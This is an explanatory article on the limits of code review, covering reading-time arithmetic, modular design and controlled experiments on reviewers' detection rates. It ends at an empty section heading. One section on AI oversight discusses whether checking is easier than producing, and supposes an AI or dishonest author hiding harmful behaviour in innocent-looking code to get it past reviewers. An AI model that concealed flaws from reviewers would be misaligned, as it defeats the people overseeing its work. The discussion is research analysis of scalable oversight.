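# How much of a large software system one expert can check, and how code review is divided among people and machines

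## What it means to check a software system

In code review, someone other than the author of a proposed change to a program reads the change before it becomes part of the program. Most large software companies and open-source projects practise it in some form, alongside two kinds of automatic check. Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with those expected. Static analysis uses a second program to examine the source code (the text that programmers write) without running it, and flags patterns that often indicate mistakes, such as a variable that is never given a value. Review differs from both because a person has to understand the code. How much code one person can understand, and so vouch for, is an old problem in software engineering. It has become more pressing since AI systems began to write code faster than people can review it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges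 and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) studies this bottleneck at a large multinational software company.

### Specifications and defects

A program is correct or incorrect only relative to its specification, a statement of what the program should do. The specification may be a long formal document, a paragraph in a task tracker, or just an understanding among the people who asked for the software. A defect is a place in the code that makes, or could make, the program depart from its specification or from its users' needs. The definition includes users' needs because a program can do exactly what its specification requires and still fail the people who use it.

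Code can still meet its specification after the specification has stopped being the right one. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Google's advertising system, which gives a numerical ID to each user, merchant and campaign. Programmers originally defined these IDs as 32-bit integers, and an ordinary (signed) 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The code worked as intended for years. Then the number of IDs grew faster than anyone had planned for, and Google's engineers realised that the IDs would overflow, possibly causing outages.

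Checking software means asking whether the code meets its specification, which engineers usually call verification, and whether the specification is the right one, which they call validation. An expert can in principle verify a program from the code and specification alone, and for some programs a computer-checked proof settles the question. Validation requires knowledge of users, the business and expected growth, much of which appears nowhere in the code. Reviewers do both, and the balance may be shifting toward validation. Among 322 developers who compared their reviewing with the time before AI-assisted coding, Newman and colleagues found that 56% reported spending more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, while 15% disagreed.

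### One small change, from author to merge

A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase (all the source code of a system or a company), submitted for review before anyone merges it into the shared code. Google calls much the same thing a changelist. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) traced the route a changelist takes at Google, using interviews, a survey and the logs of about nine million reviewed changes from 2014 to 2016.

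A programmer at Google might want to widen one of the advertising IDs from 32 to 64 bits. The programmer edits the definition of the ID and a few lines that use it, and adds a test that stores a number too big for 32 bits. The review tool then displays the diff, a view of the old and new lines that marks what has changed. Automatic analysers check the change, and the programmer can fix whatever they flag before asking anyone else to review it.

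Next the author sends the change to a reviewer. The tool can suggest one, favouring people who have recently edited or reviewed the same files. The reviewer reads the diff and comments on particular lines, perhaps asking why a neighbouring field keeps its old width. The author replies or uploads a new version. More than 80% of changes go through at most one round of this. Once the author has answered the comments, the reviewer marks the change "Looks Good To Me". Every directory also has owners, who decide whether a change to their files may go in, as Potvin and Levenberg (2016) explain in *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*. If the tests pass, the change joins the shared code.

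In the logs that Sadowski and colleagues analysed, the median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took under four hours from beginning to end.

A reviewer sees the changed lines, a little of the code around them, the author's description, and the results of the tests and analysers, but not most of the surrounding system. Nobody has time to read the rest, though reviewers rarely lack permission to. Google's engineers, for example, can open more than 99% of the files in the repository.

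The problem with the IDs is mostly in code the reviewer has not seen. Nikolov and colleagues report that Google's code used these IDs in tens of thousands of places across thousands of files. Some of those places convert the number back to 32 bits. In Java, that conversion keeps the lowest 32 bits and discards the rest, so advertiser number 4,294,967,301 would silently become advertiser number 5. The line responsible is not in the diff. It was correct when it was written and may not have changed in ten years. Other code turns IDs into text far from where it uses them, which makes them hard to find by searching. All the tests will pass unless one happens to send a large ID through one of the 32-bit conversions.

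Google's engineers handled this by searching the entire codebase. They started from the definition of an ID, found every reference to it, then the references to those references, and filtered the results automatically. People still had to decide many ambiguous cases. The engineers estimated that the full migration would have taken hundreds of person-years by hand, far more work than anyone expects from the reviewer of a 24-line diff.

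### From inspection to lightweight review

Review began as a much more elaborate procedure. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes one that IBM had been using for about three years. The inspection team normally consisted of the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator, who ran the proceedings and preferably came from an unrelated project. The procedure had five steps. First, the designer gave the team an overview, which a code inspection could skip if the team already knew the design. Each member then studied the material alone. At the meeting, one member, usually the coder, paraphrased the work aloud, piece by piece and branch by branch, while the others looked for errors. The team recorded each error but was not allowed to discuss solutions. Afterwards the author fixed the errors, and the moderator confirmed that every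 fix was in place. If the fixes affected more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

Fagan's definition of an error covered both of the questions above, since it included anything that prevented "expected or previously specified results". For the code of operating systems and similar software, he advised planning on about 125 lines an hour for individual preparation and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. He recommended sessions of no more than two hours, with at most two a day, because teams found fewer errors as they tired. He measured success by the detection rate, which is the number of errors an inspection found divided by the number in the product beforehand. In his own examples, the rate was between about two thirds and 82% for design and code inspections together. The denominator is a weak point, since it can only include errors that somebody eventually found.

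All this labour was meant to save money. Fagan estimated that fixing an error early was 10 to 100 times cheaper than fixing it in the last half of the project. But the procedure was slow and needed several busy people in a room at the same time. In 1993 the researcher Lawrence Votta found that scheduling alone wasted 20% of the time a traditional inspection took. Open-source projects, with contributors scattered around the world, could hardly hold such meetings. Most of the large ones reviewed changes by email until the late 2000s, and companies and open-source projects then moved to dedicated review tools. In the lighter form of review that resulted, reviewers work at different times, without assigned roles, and usually read only the difference between two versions of the code, whereas Fagan's teams also had the design documents in front of them.

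### What people expect of review, and what it does

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) is the best-known study of the lighter form of code review, and comes from Microsoft. Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 developers and testers review real changes and interviewed them afterwards. They then sorted 570 review comments by subject and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

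Finding defects was the most common main reason people gave for reviewing code, ranked first by 44% of programmers and 44% of managers. But only 14% of the review comments concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as more readable names or the removal of unused code. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned small logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a missed corner case, and only five concerned security. The second-largest group of comments was questions and answers about what the change meant.

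Nobody knows how many defects the changes contained, so these percentages are not a detection rate. A reviewer who comments on ten variable names and one serious error has done a good job. The sample also included only discussions with at least two comments. Bacchelli and Bird considered whether there had been few real defects to find, but rejected that explanation because of their interviews. Several interviewees complained of reviewers who looked for easy things, and one senior developer recalled colleagues who had commented on formatting while missing security problems. This is reasonable evidence that review at Microsoft fell short of its main purpose, but it doesn't show by how much.

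Programmers said that finding defects required a fuller understanding of the change than any other aim of review, and that gaining this understanding was the hardest part of reviewing. Of those surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review. One explained that judging even a small change to unfamiliar code can mean reading far more code than the change contains. And 82% said reviewers who already knew the files gave different feedback, generally deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. A reviewer's value therefore depends heavily on how well he or she already knows the code.

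Review also helps to build that knowledge. All but one of the people interviewed at Microsoft mentioned learning as a reason to review, and some managers used reviews to train a second person in code that only one or two experts understood. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to make programmers write code that others could understand, and also to ensure that more than one person knew each part. Finding bugs was a welcome but secondary benefit. When the researchers surveyed 44 engineers about a recent change, only two said that the reviewer's comments had found a bug. Review did expose engineers to more of the code. In Google's logs, the number of files an engineer had edited or reviewed was clearly larger than the number he or she had edited, although seeing a file once in a diff is a long way from understanding it.

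### How large is large

Linux, the operating-system kernel that runs on most of the world's servers and on every Android phone, is a convenient yardstick for size because anyone can download its code and count the lines. On 30 June 2026 the technology blogger sk, in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, ran four counting programs on a development version. It had 43.2 million lines across all files, about 32.4 million of them code and the rest mainly comments, blank lines and documentation. That was roughly 563,000 more lines than the previous release. According to Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, more than half of the kernel consists of drivers, the parts that operate particular pieces of hardware. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone has about 6.35 million lines, many of them machine-generated.

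Company codebases can be far larger. In January 2015 Google had about two billion lines in nine million source files, by Potvin and Levenberg's count, and its programmers submitted 16,000 changes on a typical workday. Google's advertising code alone now exceeds 500 million lines. Line counts are a crude measure, as the graphics driver shows, and nobody needs to read machine-generated tables as closely as a scheduler or an encryption routine. But even after a generous allowance for such code, tens of millions of lines remain in Linux and many times that at Google.

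### An expert who is always right

Suppose an expert could find every defect in a routine, and raise no false alarms, given enough time to understand it. How much of a system like Linux or Google's codebase could this expert vouch for?

Time limits how much code one expert can check, because understanding code takes far longer than scrolling through it, and the code keeps changing. In 2014, Google's programmers changed about 15 million lines in a typical week. The expert can also miss errors in how distant parts of the system interact. For example, he or she might correctly approve code that stores a 64-bit ID and a reporting routine written for 32-bit IDs, because each meets its own specification. If the routine then keeps only the lowest 32 bits of each ID, advertiser 4,294,967,301 becomes advertiser 5. Some code also requires specialist knowledge. A database expert who doesn't know how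 a graphics chip behaves can't understand its driver, however carefully he or she reads it. Assuming that the expert has perfect judgement doesn't remove this limit, because the assumption covers only code that the expert has understood.

This assumption is deliberately generous. If time, interactions and specialist knowledge restrict a reviewer who makes no mistakes, they restrict real reviewers at least as much. Real reviewers also miss defects in code they have read carefully, which is why Fagan gave his teams checklists and limited their meetings to four hours a day. They can think they understand code when they don't, a mistake the imaginary expert never makes. Even the imaginary expert needs a specification to judge the code against. A senior developer at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part of a review was understanding the reason for the change.

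## Theory: reading time, interactions and the spread of knowledge

### The reading-time calculation

Fagan's rules for inspections imply a limit on how fast one person can read code carefully. At 150 lines an hour, a million lines take about 6,700 hours. His limit of four hours a day allows 880 hours in a year of 220 working days. At that rate, one reader can cover 132,000 lines a year and would need a little over seven and a half years to read a million.

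This assumes that the reader remembers everything and that the code doesn't change. Suppose instead that programmers rewrite a fixed share c of the lines each year, spread evenly across a codebase of constant size. The reader then has to reread any finished lines that are rewritten. Let R be the number of lines the reader has read in their current form. Each year R rises by 132,000 and falls by c × R, so it levels off at 132,000/c. The reader can finish a million lines only if c is below 13.2%. At 10% the job takes about 14 years. At 33% the reader never knows the current form of more than 400,000 lines.

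Growth is worse than rewriting because it compounds. If a codebase of N lines grows continuously at a rate g, it has N·eᵍᵗ lines after t years, and the reader has read 132,000t of them. Plotted against time, the reader's progress is a straight line and the codebase's size is a curve that bends upward. At the highest growth rate that still lets the reader catch up, the line just touches the curve, so their heights and slopes are equal at that point: 132,000t = N·eᵍᵗ and 132,000 = gN·eᵍᵗ. Dividing one equation by the other gives t = 1/g, and substituting this gives g = 132,000/(eN). For a million lines, this is 4.9% a year, and at any higher rate one reader never catches up. At exactly that rate, the reader catches up once, after about 20 years, when the codebase has reached 2.7 million lines, and immediately falls behind again.

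Large systems far exceed these thresholds. One reader would need 245 years to read the 32.4 million lines of code in Linux, and more than four years to read the 563,000 lines that the kernel gained between two recent releases. Google's programmers changed 15 million lines a week in 2014, and reading them all would have required about 5,900 full-time readers.

The reading speed is debatable, and later experiments have measured different speeds. But even a reader ten times as fast would need 24 years to read Linux, assuming the code didn't change in the meantime.

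It makes more sense to divide the work. Eight people can read a million lines in a year, since reading time grows only in proportion to the code. Reading time therefore limits how much one person can vouch for, but an organisation can cover more code by hiring more readers. No reader then sees all of it. If the million lines form 1,000 components and each of the eight readers takes 125, no single person has read both components in about 88% of all pairs.

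### Paths, pairs and tests

A failure like the one between the 64-bit advertising IDs and the 32-bit reporting routine involves a pair of components. A system of n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 components have 4,950 pairs and 1,000 have 499,500. Google's nine million source files in 2015 formed about 40 trillion pairs.

The number of possible paths through a single routine grows even faster. A branch is a point where the program does one of two things depending on a condition. If a routine has n branches in a row with independent outcomes, it has 2ⁿ possible paths. Ten branches give 1,024 paths and thirty give more than a billion.

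These counts are alarming only if a reader has to examine every path or every pair separately. For paths, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra showed that this is often unnecessary. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives an example with two whole numbers, r and d, where r is at least zero and less than d. A fragment of code halves d (assume it divides evenly) and then, if the new d is no larger than r, subtracts it from r. Afterwards, r is still at least zero and less than d. This is because r is less than twice the new d after the halving, so if the subtraction happens, it leaves r below d but not below zero. If it doesn't happen, r was already below d.

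Repeating the fragment thirty times, starting with d equal to 2³⁰, gives more than a billion paths, one for each possible starting value of r. The same two-case argument covers all of them, because each repetition ends with the relation that the next one starts from. Dijkstra wanted programmers to build programs out of pieces like this, with one way in, one way out and an effect that a reader can state briefly. The effort of understanding a program would then grow roughly in proportion to its length. A rapidly growing number of paths is an obstacle only in code that lacks this structure, or for a reader who can't find the relation that connects the pieces.

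A tester can't take this shortcut without looking inside the program. Dijkstra gave the example of a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. From this he drew his much-quoted remark that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never "their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that this is too strong for a program with few enough inputs to try them all. For all other programs, Dijkstra concluded that people have to look inside.

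### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide whether it is correct. Such an algorithm would save a lot of reading. Rice's theorem applies to every property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what a program does rather than what its text looks like.

To prove this, suppose a tool could always tell whether a program computes the square of its input. For any program A and input i, we could write a new program that runs A on i, then returns the square of its own input. The new program computes squares if A stops, and computes nothing if A runs forever. So the tool would also reveal whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that in every case. The same argument works for any other property of a program's behaviour,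 including whether it meets its specification.

The theorem depends on the program being arbitrary. A tool can still handle most programs and return "don't know" for the rest, or reject some correct programs to avoid accepting incorrect ones. Programmers can also write in a restricted style that makes checking possible, or supply a proof along with the code for a machine to check. A program with a finite number of states can in principle be checked by exhaustive search, although the search may take as long as testing Dijkstra's multiplier.

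Rice's theorem also doesn't imply that a human expert must fail on any particular program. A reviewer who can't tell what a change does can send it back and ask for something clearer. In practice, the size of modern systems is a much bigger obstacle than undecidability.

### Relying on an interface

Parnas (1972) gave the standard answer to the problem of pairs in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. He described a module as a piece of a system that one person or group is responsible for, and its interface as what the other modules may assume about it. He compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program reads lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

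The conventional design makes each step (reading, rotating, sorting and printing) a module, and all the modules work on the same tables in memory. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a design decision from the others. Only the line-storage module contains the details of how the computer stores text. Other modules have to call a function to get, say, the third character of the second word of line five. If a programmer decides to stop packing four characters into each unit of memory, they have to change every module in the conventional design but only one in the alternative.

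The choice of design also affects how much a reader has to know. To understand the printing module in the conventional design, the reader must know something about the sorting, rotating and reading modules, because the tables make sense only to someone who knows how those modules work. Parnas wrote that such a system "will only be comprehensible as a whole". In the alternative, the reader checks each module against its own interface, then checks that every other module uses that interface correctly. The work grows with the number of connections that actually exist. If 1,000 modules each use ten others, there are 10,000 connections to check, compared with 499,500 possible pairs.

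Parnas's evidence was thin. His example was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, the alternative design had worked in a class project, and he called his verdict on comprehensibility subjective. The logic is still sound if the modules behave as their interfaces specify and the interfaces cover everything that matters.

The width of Google's advertising IDs is the kind of decision that Parnas wanted to confine to one module, but code throughout the system had come to depend on it. The interfaces in Parnas's preferred design consist mainly of function names and the number and types of their parameters. Even a carefully designed interface of this kind can omit how long a call takes, how much memory it uses or what happens when two calls overlap, so two modules that both match their interfaces can still fail when used together.

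A reader who relies on interfaces also trusts that somebody has checked the modules behind them, and small doubts about each module add up. If each component is correct with probability p, Dijkstra put the chance that a program of N components is correct at something like pᴺ. For 1,000 components at 99.9% each, the chance is 37%. An expert who checks 100 of them without making a mistake raises it only to 41%. The formula treats errors as independent, which they often aren't, but it gives a fair idea of how little one flawless reviewer can raise the chance that a large system is correct.

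### The burden of knowledge

Even with plenty of time and clean interfaces, readers can't understand some code because they don't know its subject. The economist Benjamin Jones has modelled how this problem grows as knowledge accumulates. His paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”* (2008) is about inventors, and starts from the fact that everyone is born knowing almost nothing. Inventors have to learn what is already known before adding to it, and the amount to learn grows every year.

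In the model, people who decide to become inventors choose a field and how broad a slice of its underlying knowledge to learn. If b is the breadth of the slice and D is the depth of knowledge in the field, an education takes an amount of study equal to (b × D) raised to some positive power. A broader education leads to more ideas but takes more study. When D doubles, an inventor who studies only as much as before has to halve b.

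Jones derives different predictions for comparisons over time and comparisons between fields. Over time, as knowledge deepens and the market for inventions grows, inventors study longer, specialise more narrowly and need larger teams to put their ideas into practice. Between fields at any one time, only specialisation and teamwork should differ. Length of education should not, because people move into better-paid fields until incomes are equal, and then nobody will accept a longer education in one field than in another. The invention of the microprocessor illustrates the need for teams. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture but didn't really know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin, who did.

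Jones tested these predictions on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between consecutive patents.

To compare fields, he measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their solo inventors were less likely to change fields. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors and amusement devices 1.41. Yet the average age at first patent was 29 in 31 of the 36 technical categories. The similar ages are the best evidence for the model in particular, because under a less specific account of growing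 knowledge, people in deeper fields would start later.

The trends over time are weaker evidence because funding rules and career incentives could also produce bigger teams and later starts. The age data cover a quarter of the inventors whose postal codes Jones had, and he notes that this quarter was not a random sample.

Jones's model probably describes the checking of whole software systems better than the writing of their parts, although Jones had no data on reviewers. A programmer can call an encryption library without knowing any cryptography, just as a biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one. Knowledge behind a good interface doesn't add to the programmer's burden, which is one reason a small team can now build things that once took a large company. But it does add to the burden of anyone who wants to vouch for the whole system, including the library.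 Suppose a system draws on ten specialisms, and each takes three years to learn well enough to judge its code. One person would need thirty years to learn them all, and the early lessons would be out of date by the end. Ten people could learn one each in three years, but each would have to take the others' word for most of the system.

### Knowledge that is not in the code

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that even a specialist could learn everything important about a program by reading it. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, borrowing the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world, why the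 part is the way it is, and how best to change the program to meet a new demand.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. A second group wanted to extend it, and the group that wrote it gave them the annotated code, extensive design notes and a promise of advice. The second group was capable and motivated. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have ruined the design, although the compiler already had facilities for the purpose and the documentation discussed them at length. Each time, the first group saw the problem instantly and suggested a simple alternative. Later, other programmers took over the compiler without the first group's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure ineffective.

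He also described a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage and relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code. Other groups ran individual installations and had full documentation, but they kept running into problems that the first group could easily solve.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", and advised throwing the old code away and letting a new team start again.

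Two anecdotes are too little evidence for "impossible", and Naur softened the claim a few lines later, saying that revival was at best costly and might produce a different theory from the original. His examples are also mostly about changing programs well, and he accepted that programmers can often make a change in several correct ways, only some of which suit the design. An expert checking only whether code meets its specification can manage with less than the full theory. But someone who wants to know why an ID is 32 bits wide, and whether that is still a good idea, may have to ask a person who was there when the width was chosen. When a coding agent (an AI system that writes and submits changes with little step-by-step direction) builds a program by itself, there may be no such person, and in Naur's terms the program would then be dead from the start.

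### Is checking easier than producing?

All this makes checking look hard, yet some prominent plans for supervising AI systems depend on checking work being easier than producing it. These plans come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that "evaluation is easier than generation" across many domains. If he is right, AI systems could do most alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating it.

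Leike's examples range from mathematical puzzles to football, where spectators who could never play professionally can see who is winning. He also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees reached the same decision on 77% of papers. But even two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement doesn't show that the decisions were right.

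Leike was less confident about code. If an AI system may have hidden something harmful in a program, running the program to see what happens isn't safe. He suggested that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding the hidden flaw, in which case delegating the work would have saved no effort.

A narrower version of the claim fits code review better. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues wrote in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs", and gave this as a reason to train a language model to criticise answers. Leike made the same point in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, using the example of an AI system that writes an entire codebase. People would struggle to evaluate the code reliably because of the subtle bugs it might contain, but if a second AI system pointed out possible bugs, they could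 judge much more easily whether each one was real.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that checking is not easier than producing in general. The intuition that it is comes largely from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are slow to solve. But since NP is defined to include only problems with easily checked solutions, this belief doesn't show that checking is easy for other problems. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Anybody can do this in one line, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

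His opponents answer that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A customer can insist on one that obviously stops, or one that comes with a proof. This is a good answer if the program's author is honest. A dishonest author might write a program that looks obviously fine and isn't, and experience is a poor guide to how often this would work, because people don't notice the flaws that fool them. In some contests, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. The tricks tend to be easy to recognise once someone has explained them, but that is no reassurance about tricks nobody has explained.

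In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that he and Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, differ mainly over how easy it is to check solutions. He takes Christiano to think it is generally easy, and says that if he agreed, he would regard delegation as "fundamentally viable".

For code, much of the disagreement disappears if one distinguishes confirming a reported defect from establishing that there are none. If somebody reports that a routine cuts large advertising IDs down to 32 bits, an expert can run one such ID through the routine and look at the result. Google's engineers had to search the whole codebase to establish that no routine anywhere does this. One failing input is enough to prove that a program has a defect, but showing that it has none takes either a proof or a test of every input.

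Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years to write, while almost anyone can quickly see whether it is working. People who say that software is easy to check often have a few such examples in mind. But using the site only shows people that it works for them on the pages they try, not whether a carefully worded request would expose another user's private messages.

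An AI reviewer that reports defects moves this difficulty from the person to the reviewer. Saunders and colleagues describe the arrangement in terms of complexity theory, defining a good answer as one for which no criticism exists that a person would recognise as valid. The person has the easy part, judging one criticism at a time, while the reviewer has to find a valid criticism whenever one exists and explain it well enough for the person to see that it is valid. Saunders and colleagues warn that a model may detect flaws it can't explain.

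An expert who confirms and fixes ten reported defects therefore still needs to know the search's detection rate to estimate how many defects remain. There is probably about one left if the rate was 90%, and ten if it was 50%.

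## Controlled experiments: how many defects one reviewer finds

To measure a detection rate, researchers have to know how many defects the code contains. So they usually give many people the same short program, with defects already identified or planted by the researchers, and count how many each person finds.

### Half the faults in 62 lines

The British computer scientist Les Hatton ran a controlled experiment with professional engineers and published the results in 2008 as *Testing the Value of Checklists in Code Inspections*. The engineers had 30 minutes to read a 62-line C program with about 26 known faults. That is 124 lines an hour, almost exactly the speed Fagan recommended for individual preparation.

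Even with half an hour to inspect 62 lines of code, engineers working alone in Hatton's experiment found 53% of the faults on average and missed about 12. Pairs found 76%. The fastest individuals found faults about ten times as fast as the slowest. Some engineers had a checklist of things to look for, but Hatton found no evidence across 308 inspections that checklists helped.

### What a second reader adds

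If each reader independently has a probability p of finding any given fault, the probability that k readers all miss it is (1 − p)ᵏ. Together they should therefore find a share 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of the faults. With p = 0.53 the formula gives 78% for two readers, close to the 76% that Hatton's pairs found. It gives 90% for three readers and 95% for four.

Vouching for the program requires confidence that the readers have found every fault. Four such readers would miss 1.3 of the 26 faults on average, but they would have only a 27% chance of finding them all. Raising that chance above 95% would take nine readers, even though the program has only 62 lines of code.

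Outside experiments, nobody knows the total number of faults, but two readers can estimate it by comparing their lists. The method is called capture-recapture, after the way biologists count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose the first reader finds *a* faults, the second finds *b*, and *q* faults are on both lists. If the readers are independent, the second should find the same share of the first reader's faults as of all *n* faults in the program. So *q/a = b/n*, which gives *n = ab/q*.

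Hatton's averages provide an example. Each reader finds about 14 of the 26 faults, and a pair finds about 20 between them, so both readers find about 8 of the same faults. The estimated total is 14 × 14/8, or 24.5. The readers would conclude that four or five faults remain, when the true number is six.

The method can fail badly when some faults are much harder to find than others. If 13 of the 26 faults are obvious to everyone and the other 13 are so obscure that nobody sees them, both readers list the same 13 faults. The formula then gives 13 × 13/13 = 13, and the readers wrongly conclude that none are left. Additional readers would find the same 13 faults and reach the same wrong conclusion.

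### Teams at work on real code

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) studied reviewers doing their ordinary jobs. A team at Lucent Technologies was writing a compiler for the company's telephone-switch programmers, with more than 55,000 new lines of C++. Over 18 months, the researchers randomly assigned each of 88 inspections to one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers, drawn at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. When there were two teams, the researchers also randomized whether the code's author would fix the defects the first team found before the second team started. A piece of code typically had about 300 lines, and reviewers generally kept to the company's limit of 300 lines over at most two hours.

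Single reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines than pairs did, so the researchers ended the single-reviewer trials early. But teams of four found no more than pairs, and splitting four reviewers into two separate pairs didn't help either.

By contrast, the formula for independent readers predicts that, at Hatton's detection rate, going from two readers to four should raise the share of defects found from 78% to 95%. The lists that Lucent's reviewers drew up before their meetings seldom overlapped, so almost everything the extra reviewers found should have been new. Porter and colleagues suspected that the meetings were the cause, because teams of four threw out more of the points their members had raised, possibly including some real defects. The result could also be due to chance, since the experiment compared 26 inspections by pairs with 13 by teams of four, all of different code,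 and only seven inspections had a single reviewer. The experiment gives reason to doubt that every extra reader helps as much as the formula implies, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

Porter and colleagues also tried capture-recapture and rejected it, partly because reviewers often found completely different defects, which makes q zero and leaves the formula with no answer. A small overlap could mean that each reviewer had found a small share of a large number of defects, or that the reviewers noticed different kinds of defect and together had found most of them. The researchers could not tell which was true without knowing the total they were trying to estimate.

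Only 13% of the issues that reviewers noted before the meetings were defects that affected how the program worked. The rest concerned style and readability or required no change. Bacchelli and Bird found a similar share in much less formal reviews at Microsoft, where 14% of comments were about defects. Reviewers discovered 30% of the defects during the meetings. Earlier studies had put that share between 5% and about 25%, so it's unclear how much modern review loses by having no meeting.

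### Defects that reviewers don't look for

Some reviewers miss defects they could recognise, because they are reading for something else. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 146 participants, most of whom worked in software. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java from a system for managing employees' holidays. The researchers had planted a security flaw in the code but didn't mention security.

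The flaw was an SQL injection for 80 participants, one of the best-known weaknesses in web software. The code put the user's text directly into a database query, so an attacker could enter part of a query and change what the database returned. The other 66 participants had a version that let employees buy extra days of holiday but didn't check that the number was positive, so anyone who entered minus five days would receive money instead of paying it.

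In the first review, 52 of the 80 participants whose code contained the SQL injection (65%) found it, but only 14 of the 66 whose code contained the unchecked number (21%) did. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection, and another seven found the unchecked number. The remaining 60 participants (41% of the total) never found the flaw in their version.

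The warning helped nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection, so many of them already knew enough to recognise it. One reviewer reported looking mainly for good programming practices the first time. The warning helped much less with the unchecked number, even though a reviewer can find that defect without special knowledge of security, just by considering what happens if the number is negative. Braz and colleagues think the warning helped more with SQL injection because textbooks describe a standard attack, so reviewers recognise the pattern on sight.

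Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) followed this up in *Less is More* by giving 150 participants different instructions for reviewing 160 lines of Java. The code registered new website users and had two planted vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's private information to a log file when a database operation failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

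| Instructions to reviewers | Participants | Found the leak into the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist matched to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. This figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of reviewers who found the vulnerability divided by the number who didn't. The instruction alone roughly tripled the percentage of reviewers who found the MD5 problem and raised the percentage who found the leak about fifteenfold, although the second figure depends on a single success among 33 people.

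The checklists added no statistically significant benefit, which agrees with Hatton's result. This is perhaps more surprising here, because both checklists included items that pointed to the planted flaws. A likely reason is that reviewers who are reminded to look for a flaw can still lack the knowledge to recognize it. Of the 16 people who had the security instruction without a checklist and missed the MD5 problem, seven blamed a lack of knowledge or experience.

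However, an experiment with 70 participants by the psychologist Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves at the University of Zurich found that checklists can make the search for errors more efficient, according to the Swiss research magazine Horizons. Efficiency depends on effort as well as on the number of defects found, so this finding may not contradict the other two results. On present evidence, telling reviewers what kind of problem to look for helps a lot, and a detailed list adds little once they have been told.

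If reviewers work independently and each has a 3% chance of noticing the leak, the chance that at least one of ten notices it is 26%. For three reviewers with a 46% chance each, it is 85%. A few reviewers looking for the right thing can easily do better than a large group looking for something else.

Even reviewers who concentrate on security miss a good deal. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers hired 30 developers to search a small web application for security flaws. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and nobody found all seven. Developers with more years of experience did not reliably do better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of them may have seemed more skilled partly because they reported suspicions more readily.

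### Reading speed at Cisco

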